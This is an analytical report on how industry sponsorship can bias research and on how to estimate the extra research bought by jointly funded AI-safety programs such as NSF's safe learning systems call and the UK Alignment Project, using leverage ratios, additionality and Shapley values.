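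*Selective publication* can make even a useless product look effective. If a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, it can expect about one to look like a success, and it can publish only that one. The risk-of-bias checklist covers whether a published trial left out some of its outcomes, but it can't reveal unpublished trials. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that sponsor agreements that restrict academic authors' independence are common in medicine.

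*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of *interpretation* from the technology industry. It compares the statistical standards in several studies by Meta's researchers and their academic partners. In a study of the 2020 US election, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as an effect. Such corrections are good practice, but Meta's researchers had used the usual limit when they reported that the platform increased voter turnout, and a looser one of 0.1 when they reported benefits to well-being. A company that holds evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit will tend to find more benefits.

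Researchers' *hope of future support* can shape a study without any action by the sponsor, as the alcohol trial at NIH suggests.

A sponsor can also influence results by choosing which researchers to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce welcome results and then does not interfere with their work. No scientist has to change their mind or distort a result. In research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, for example, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of the funding.

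This last mechanism is the one that a firewall at selection can stop:

| Mechanism | What happens if the partner has no part in selection |
|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Mostly stopped, unless the reviewers also depend on the partner |
| Choice of question | Continues if the partner helped to set the topic or write the call |
| Choice of comparison | Continues, though independent reviewers may notice a weak design |
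| Selective publication | Continues unless the agreement requires publication |
| Interpretation | Continues, because it happens after the award |
| Hope of future support | Continues as long as the partner might pay again |

Amazon's exclusion from NSF's review of fairness projects was therefore useful, but it addressed only part of the problem. HEI goes further by publishing every result with an independent commentary.

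### Company ties in computing research

In computing, researchers have mostly counted ties to companies. Measuring bias is much harder, because there is no obvious "favorable" result for a new way to train a model, as there is for a drug tested against a placebo.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known early attempt to answer this question, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after reports linking smoking to cancer, tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to protect public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, most of them unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers often decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and looked for other causes of lung cancer,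 such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla saw technology companies' spending on AI ethics as a similar reaction to bad publicity, and gave Amazon's program with NSF as an example. They then looked up the published CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%), or 32 of 33 if PhD funding and past jobs also counted.

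The last number includes a student internship from decades ago, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In the paper's own table, 58% of all the AI professors with known funding had also received company money, which weakens any suggestion that companies were singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies set out to distort research. Lawsuits revealed the tobacco industry's intentions by exposing its internal documents, and no comparable set of documents existed for technology companies.

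Two later studies with bigger samples measured how often companies fund AI papers or employ their authors, but not whether the findings favored the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead, in 58,687 papers on language processing. At least one author was affiliated with a company on 28% of the papers overall, and on more than a third of those from 2024.

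Many industry ties go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted a tie if any author had worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period that the journal's disclosure policy covers. Half of the papers (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% of the papers mentioned one. Of 82 peer reviewers whose names the journals published, about 30% also had ties recent enough to disclose.

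These figures could be wrong in both directions. Past collaboration was the most common tie, so a paper with ten authors counts even if only one of them once wrote an unrelated paper with a Google employee. On the other hand, when the researchers compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The paper is a preprint, and its authors haven't released their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check the count. (The authors disclosed that a center to which two of them belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.)

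Undisclosed company ties also occur in AI policy research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) identifies an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research, did not disclose their company affiliations. According to Bosten and Kleinberg, the main association for language processing did not require authors at its conferences to declare conflicts of interest.

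### What company researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a test of topic choice in AI safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while university researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias.

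Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest risks to people who use AI products, such as "misinformation" and "hospital". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of these risks. The gap was wider on some topics, such as misinformation, which the universities' papers mentioned nearly three times as often in proportion to their output. But a larger share of the companies' papers dealt with accuracy, which includes the problem of chatbots making things up (24 of 1,527 papers, compared with 28 of the universities' 3,578). This fits a commercial explanation, since customers complain about a chatbot that invents facts, while the victims of misinformation are often people other than the customers.

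However, the counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use different words. The preference for alignment research isn't necessarily commercial. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, and a foundation with no product to sell could share that view. Above all, they compared authors by employer, so a university team with a company grant would still count as academic. The study therefore can't show what joint funding does.

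The social media study, by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, dealt more directly with funding. They sorted their papers into five topics and found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers toward blaming users, or they may have supported people who already studied users. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would have much the same effect on the published research.

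### Research that needs a company's permission

A company can influence a study of its AI model without funding the study, because the researchers depend on the company for access. They may need credits to run queries, permission to do things the company's terms forbid, or logs of how customers use the model.

Credits are the easiest form of company support to replace with cash. For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a Swiss public grant paid for about $70 of queries to AI models, and the researchers took nothing from AI companies. Their disclosure checklist covers free computing and model access as well as money, which would be a sensible rule for any joint program. Larger experiments cost far more, but a host can still pay for them in cash.

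A company's permission to test its models is harder to replace than its money. Stanford HAI's brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibited much independent safety testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal and technical protection. The study behind the brief covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so some policies have probably changed. But OpenAI still warns developers that it may temporarily revoke access to some models if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. This is a reasonable precaution against criminals, but researchers testing whether a model will help with hacking produce the same kind of traffic.

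Only the developer has the logs of its own service, so a university can measure how often a model flatters an imaginary user but not how often it flatters real customers. Strauss and colleagues add that partnerships between companies and academics typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

Social media platforms gave academics plenty of data in the mid-2010s and then cut most of it off. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in a data-sharing program with Meta waited almost two years for data, and had published several papers before they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There was no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to check it against. In a later collaboration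 on the 2020 election, every experiment needed Meta's approval, and the independent observer called this "independence by permission".

Restricted access can also make a model look safer than it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get limited access, information and time. A team with two weeks to look for a dangerous ability may miss one that it would have found in three months. With wider access, evaluators could leak trade secrets and the company's staff must spend time helping them, though the report describes both problems as manageable.

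A firewall at selection doesn't protect against this, because the company can act after the award. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that developers promise not to take researchers to court or suspend their accounts for finding flaws. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends fast appeals for researchers, stable versions of models, and an access program with an independent mediator. The mediator is the most useful of these for a joint program, because someone other than the company would handle access requests.

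Researchers can avoid the problem by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. But their findings may not hold for the strongest closed models, which are often the ones people worry about most.

### The case for taking the money

Even the critics don't want companies and academics to separate completely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose an absolute firewall because collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise and brings their ideas into products. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that companies and joint teams produced several of the most important advances in language processing. They also cite Italian research in which academics' output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared.

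If researchers refused sponsors' money, some studies would not happen. A biased estimate of how often a model deceives its users may be better than none, provided that readers know who paid and can see the method. The medical evidence partly supports this view. Sponsored trials were about as rigorous as others by the usual standards, and a ratio of 1.27 means that many still had results the sponsor didn't want.

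Companies also have good reasons to want bad news about their models. A developer that learns of a flaw before its customers do can fix it cheaply and avoid a lawsuit. This argument is strongest when a fix exists. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' examples of companies that suppressed their own research, such as asbestos makers and Exxon on climate change, no fix would have preserved the profits. AI companies can probably be fairly good partners for research on a filter that fails or a test that gives the wrong answer, but they are more likely to be bad partners when the research might show that a profitable kind of product can't be made safe.

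### No direct measurement in AI safety

No one seems to have studied whether jointly funded AI safety research favors the companies that help pay for it. The evidence from medicine makes some bias plausible, and the studies of computing show that company ties are common, but neither is enough to estimate how large the bias would be in a program with a public host and independent reviewers.

Even the medical studies don't measure the effect of joint funding separately. Cochrane's reviewers say industry sponsorship includes studies that a company only partly funds. The figures Katan reports for experiments with drinks put studies with mixed funding in the same group as studies with no company money.

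A similar comparison would be difficult for AI safety now. If half of the independent papers were favorable, a study would need roughly 210 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for drugs. NSF and Amazon supported 34 projects, and the Alignment Project about 60. Many of these will produce theorems or training methods that are neither favorable nor unfavorable to a company.

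A host could run a smaller test sooner by giving several teams the same transcripts of a model's conversations, paying some from the company's contribution and others from public money, and asking each how often the model misled its users. If the teams with company money consistently reported lower rates, the host would have some direct evidence of bias. It would need to choose the teams at random from a list of qualified applicants, because otherwise a difference might only reflect who had been willing to take the company's money.

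## How much extra research the joint money buys

The best reason to accept a partner's money, despite the risk of bias, is that it pays for research nobody would otherwise do. Announcements of joint programs give the size of the fund but seldom offer evidence of how much extra research it pays for, so readers can easily assume that all of it does.

### Three ways to measure a joint program

Suppose one funder contributes C and its partners contribute P.

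| Quantity | Formula | How a funder can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Total pot | C + P | From the agreements |
| Leverage ratio | P ÷ C | From the agreements |
| Additionality | R₁ − R₀ | R₁ from the accounts, R₀ only by estimate |

R₁ is all spending on this kind of research with the program in place. R₀, which nobody can observe, is what the spending would have been without it.

A funder that boasts of its leverage is usually claiming that its own money brought in the partners' money, which the ratio in the table doesn't show. Testing that claim requires an estimate of what the partners would have spent on the same research anyway, P₀. The corrected ratio is (P − P₀) ÷ C.

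A project can have a high ratio and still produce very little research. The NIH alcohol trial had about $3.40 in private pledges for each public dollar, but it ended after enrolling 105 people. The Gates Foundation's ratio in Grand Challenges was only about 7 cents on the dollar, yet many of those projects probably wouldn't have happened without the foundation.

### Open Philanthropy's $5 million

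NSF's program on safe learning systems had a planned total of $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The simple ratio is therefore 3 to 1. The corrected ratio depends on what NSF would have done alone:

| NSF's spending on the same research without the deal | NSF money the grant brought in | Corrected ratio | Extra safety research if the $5 million was new to safety | Extra safety research if it was not |
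|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15 million | 3 to 1 | $20 million | $15 million |
| $5 million | $10 million | 2 to 1 | $15 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | 1 to 1 | $10 million | $5 million |
| $15 million | $0 | 0 | $5 million | $0 |
| $20 million | −$5 million | −1 to 1 | $0 | −$5 million |

In the bottom row, NSF would have run the whole program alone, and the grant let it move $5 million to another part of computer science. The last column probably applies to Open Philanthropy, which took the money from its AI risk budget and would likely have spent it on other safety work. If the bottom row is also right, the partnership reduced total spending on safety.

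It's hard to say which row is closest to the truth. NSF could certainly have afforded the program. Its share was about $7.5 million a year, and it planned to spend about $1.04 billion through its computing directorate in fiscal 2023. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, the agency put over $800 million into AI that year. NSF had also held its own workshop on AI safety in 2022, but it issued no further call after the two planned rounds, which is weak evidence that it wouldn't have started the program alone.

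The actual awards change even the simple ratio. In the headline announcing the first round, NSF said it was investing $10.9 million. The announcement named the partners but didn't separate their money from NSF's, so a reader could credit NSF with money that Open Philanthropy also counts as its own. There is no published total for the second round, but two later awards, at Illinois and Georgia Tech, add $1.2 million.

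| Awards counted | Total | Open Philanthropy's part | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, if it used half the grant | $10.9 million | $2.5 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| First round, if it used the whole grant | $10.9 million | $5 million | 1.2 to 1 |
| First round and the two later awards | $12.1 million | $5 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Both rounds, if the second met its $10 million plan | $20.9 million | $5 million | 3.2 to 1 |

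The projects allow a rough guess at the corrected ratio. Six of the 11 first-round projects were about robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems, which NSF also funds through other programs. Suppose those six teams would have won NSF money anyway. At the average of about $990,000 each, they account for $5.9 million. If the first round used half of Open Philanthropy's grant, NSF's share was $8.4 million, of which about $2.5 million was new, and the corrected ratio was 1 to 1. If the two projects on reinforcement learning would also have won NSF money anyway, the ratio falls to about 0.2 to 1.

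This estimate treats a project as either new or not new, which is too crude. A control engineer who would have worked on drones anyway may have spent more time proving them safe because NSF required a safety plan. The grant could have changed what NSF's money bought without changing how much NSF spent.

High leverage can also be a concern, because if Open Philanthropy did bring in $15 million, a private foundation redirected $15 million of public research money. People who share its view of AI risk may welcome that, but they would probably be less pleased if a company claimed to have redirected public money to research on its own products.

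### The same pounds, claimed several times

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the £27 million Alignment Project. Other funders gave £21.4 million, or £3.80 for every £1 from OpenAI. Most of that can't be due to OpenAI, because the fund already had over £15 million when it opened in July 2025, and OpenAI announced its contribution on February 19, 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Even if OpenAI had attracted all the other new money in February, about £6.4 million, its corrected ratio would be 1.1 to 1. There is no public evidence that it attracted any.

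OpenAI claims only that its money funds more projects (about twelve, at the average grant size), which requires no leverage.

It is less certain that these projects were all extra. The UK AI Security Institute might have found the £5.6 million elsewhere, and some of the teams might have found another funder. OpenAI might also have spent the money on its own alignment research. The projects that depended on OpenAI were presumably the ones reviewers ranked lowest among the winners, since the best would have won with a smaller fund. The institute's announcement gave three projects as examples, including one by well-known economists at Yale and MIT. If those three ranked near the top, they are weak evidence of what the last £5.6 million bought.

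The British government's ratio is impossible to calculate because the government hasn't published its share. If taxpayers provided £5 million, others added £4.40 for each public pound. If taxpayers provided £10 million, others added £1.70, and at £15 million they added 80 pence. The few contributions with published values put the government's share at no more than about £21 million, which would mean others added at least about 30 pence per public pound.

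The government has a better claim than OpenAI to have brought in the other money, because it created the fund the others joined. But several partners were likely to pay for safety research anyway. Schmidt Sciences, for example, runs its own safety fund. The institute could count money from ARIA and UK Research and Innovation as leverage, but the Treasury shouldn't, since taxpayers fund all three.

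Each funder can subtract its own contribution from the pot and call the rest leverage. If the institute and its 15 partners all did this, their claims would add up to 15 times the pot, or £405 million.

Better estimates of what would have happened otherwise don't entirely remove the problem. Suppose a foundation and a ministry each offer £5 million on condition that the other does too. If either withdrew, there would be no program, so each can truthfully say that its money led to £10 million of research. But adding the two claims gives £20 million of research from a £10 million program. One solution, the *Shapley value* from game theory, averages what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds £10 million, so each gets credit for £5 million.

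### Credits, pledges and staff time

Amazon valued its cloud credits for the Alignment Project at up to £5 million. A credit has at least three possible values: the list price, what the computing costs the company to supply, and what the researchers would have paid for it in cash. Large customers rarely pay list price, and a company with idle machines can supply computing for much less.

Suppose, using invented figures, that £5 million of credits costs Amazon £2 million to supply, and that researchers given cash would have spent only £3 million on computing. If the £27 million includes the credits at list price, the fund is worth £25 million to researchers. Counting the credits at list price makes Amazon look more generous but lowers its leverage ratio. With £22 million from other funders, the ratio is 4.4 to 1 at list price and 11 to 1 at Amazon's cost.

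A low value isn't always right, though. If a company lends researchers a model that nobody else can use, the access has no list price and may be worth more to them than money. It is safest to report credits separately, along with the amount researchers used.

The UK AI Security Institute also lists venture capital among the support it offers, but doesn't say how much. £1 million of investment and £1 million of grants add up to £2 million, but the investor may get the money back with a profit.

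Pledges cause a simpler error. Amazon and NSF pledged equal amounts for research on fairness, but in the last round Amazon probably paid at most about 50 cents for each of NSF's dollars. A host can avoid the confusion by publishing what each partner has pledged, what the program has awarded, and what researchers have received. (NSF did keep one source of inflation out of its total for safe learning systems, by forbidding universities to volunteer contributions of their own.)

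Most totals leave out the work of the host's staff. If experts spent three days on each of the 101 shortlisted teams in the Alignment Project, and half an hour on each of the 800 first applications, that work alone would take about 350 working days. The salaries would be small compared with £27 million. The time matters more, because some of these experts could have been doing alignment research. The 41 shortlisted teams that won nothing also lost time on their proposals. A full estimate of additionality would subtract the research that all these people gave up.

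### Whether public money attracts other money

Economists have studied for decades whether public research money in general leads companies and charities to spend more of their own ("crowding in") or less, because the government is already paying ("crowding out").

In *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research*, Sussex, Feng and colleagues (2016) compared government and charity spending in Britain with private spending across ten groups of diseases from 1982 to 2008. They used a vector error correction model, which separates the long-run relationship between several data series from short-term movements around it. Nobody publishes drug companies' spending by disease, so they estimated it from the share of company scientists' papers on each disease.

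In the study's best model, when public spending rose by 1%, company spending eventually rose by 0.81%, an elasticity of 0.81. In 2012 companies spent £4.21 billion and public funders £3.43 billion. Multiplying the elasticity by the ratio of company to public spending shows that each extra public pound went with about £0.99 from companies. Allowing for a jump in public spending in 1993 lowered the elasticity to 0.68, and the overall range was £0.83 to £1.07 per extra public pound. About 44% of the extra company money came within a year, and the rest took decades.

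The elasticity depends on the assumed delay between spending money and publishing a paper, and ranged from 0.38 to 1.12 with other delays. In the tests, public and private spending also each seemed to help predict the other, so Sussex and colleagues call the result only a positive association. A later review, *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, also calls it a correlation.

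American universities are a closer match for the programs in AI safety. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) tracked changes within 3,460 departments at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. They used each department's earlier funding to help separate the effect of federal money from other influences. A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with rises of 0.41% in nonprofit funding, 0.47% in industry funding and 0.22% in state and local funding. They don't claim to have shown causation, and their model failed a standard test of whether earlier funding could be used this way, though that test is unreliable in models like theirs.

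These percentages look fairly similar to the British ones, but the sums are much smaller. In the life sciences at public universities, an extra $224,000 of federal money was associated with about $12,800 more from nonprofits and $8,900 more from industry, or roughly 10 cents per federal dollar. Nonprofits and companies provide so little of a university's research money that a small percentage rise in their funding adds few dollars. Sussex and colleagues counted drug companies' spending on their own research, which is far larger.

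For mathematics and computer science as a whole, Lanahan and colleagues found no effect that held up in all their models. In the departments with the most research money, the elasticities were 1.06 for nonprofits and 1.21 for industry. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for nonprofits runs from almost zero to about 2.1. Elasticities compare percentage changes, so a value above 1 can still mean much less than a dollar of outside money for each federal dollar. Federal agencies provided 74% of the money in these fields. If industry provided 6%, an elasticity of 1.21 would mean about 10 cents of company money for each federal dollar.

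Lanahan and colleagues cite two earlier American estimates that fall between these results. One is 62 cents of industry money for each federal dollar of basic research, and the other is 26 cents of non-federal money for each federal dollar in academic life sciences. All four estimates suggest that public money attracts other money on average.

### Why the averages don't settle a single program

An average doesn't show how much programs differ. If half of all public grants brought in two dollars each and the other half brought in nothing, the average would be one dollar, even though no grant brought in that amount.

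Public funding of medical research also attracts private spending for a reason that doesn't apply to much of AI safety. After a public laboratory discovers how a disease works, a company spends its own money turning the discovery into a drug it can sell. A company might also spend money developing a better method of testing AI models, but it has much less reason to follow up a proof that some kind of system can't be made safe.

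These studies mostly test whether private money follows public money, whereas Open Philanthropy's claim to leverage would need public money to follow private money. Sussex and colleagues have a little evidence on this. Public spending tended to rise when company spending was above its usual level relative to public spending, but this response was only about a fifth as strong as the companies' own adjustment. *Government and charity funding of cancer research* found little evidence in either direction for charities and governments, the combination in NSF's program.

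Finally, even if a new fund raises total spending by its full amount, the amount of research may rise by much less. If a field has few qualified people, the fund may mostly move them from one safety project to another, or pay more for the same work.

### Records that would give an answer

NSF's budget plans from before the agreement would be the most useful for estimating what it would have spent without the partnership. The negotiations with Open Philanthropy reportedly began in early 2022, so the relevant plans date from 2021 or the first weeks of 2022. Later plans may already assume the partnership. Published budgets aren't detailed enough. The smallest of the three NSF divisions behind the call had about $200 million in fiscal 2023, so a program costing NSF $7.5 million a year wouldn't stand out. Before signing, future partners could each record what they expect to spend if the deal fails,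 then publish it when the program ends.

Rejected proposals show what happens to similar research without the program. The Alignment Project could trace the 41 shortlisted teams that got no grant. Suppose the institute finds that 30 of them did the work within two years with other money. About 73% of the research then happened anyway, and if the same were true of the winners, only about 16 of the 60 funded projects would have depended on the program. The number could be lower, because the winners may be stronger teams that find other funders more easily. Comparing teams just above the cutoff with those just below it would reduce this problem, though few teams would be that close. The institute could publish the totals without naming anyone.

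A host can also count researchers who are new to the field. An auction economist who moves into AI alignment is better evidence of extra research than a safety researcher who changes sponsors. By that measure, Canada's part of the fund looks weak, since CIFAR already supported most of its winners. NSF has a list of everyone involved in each proposal it received and could check their earlier publications and grants. It would have to read the work as well as the titles, because applicants can describe an old project as safety research when safety funding is available. It should check again two or three years after the grants end, when researchers who came only for the money will probably have left.
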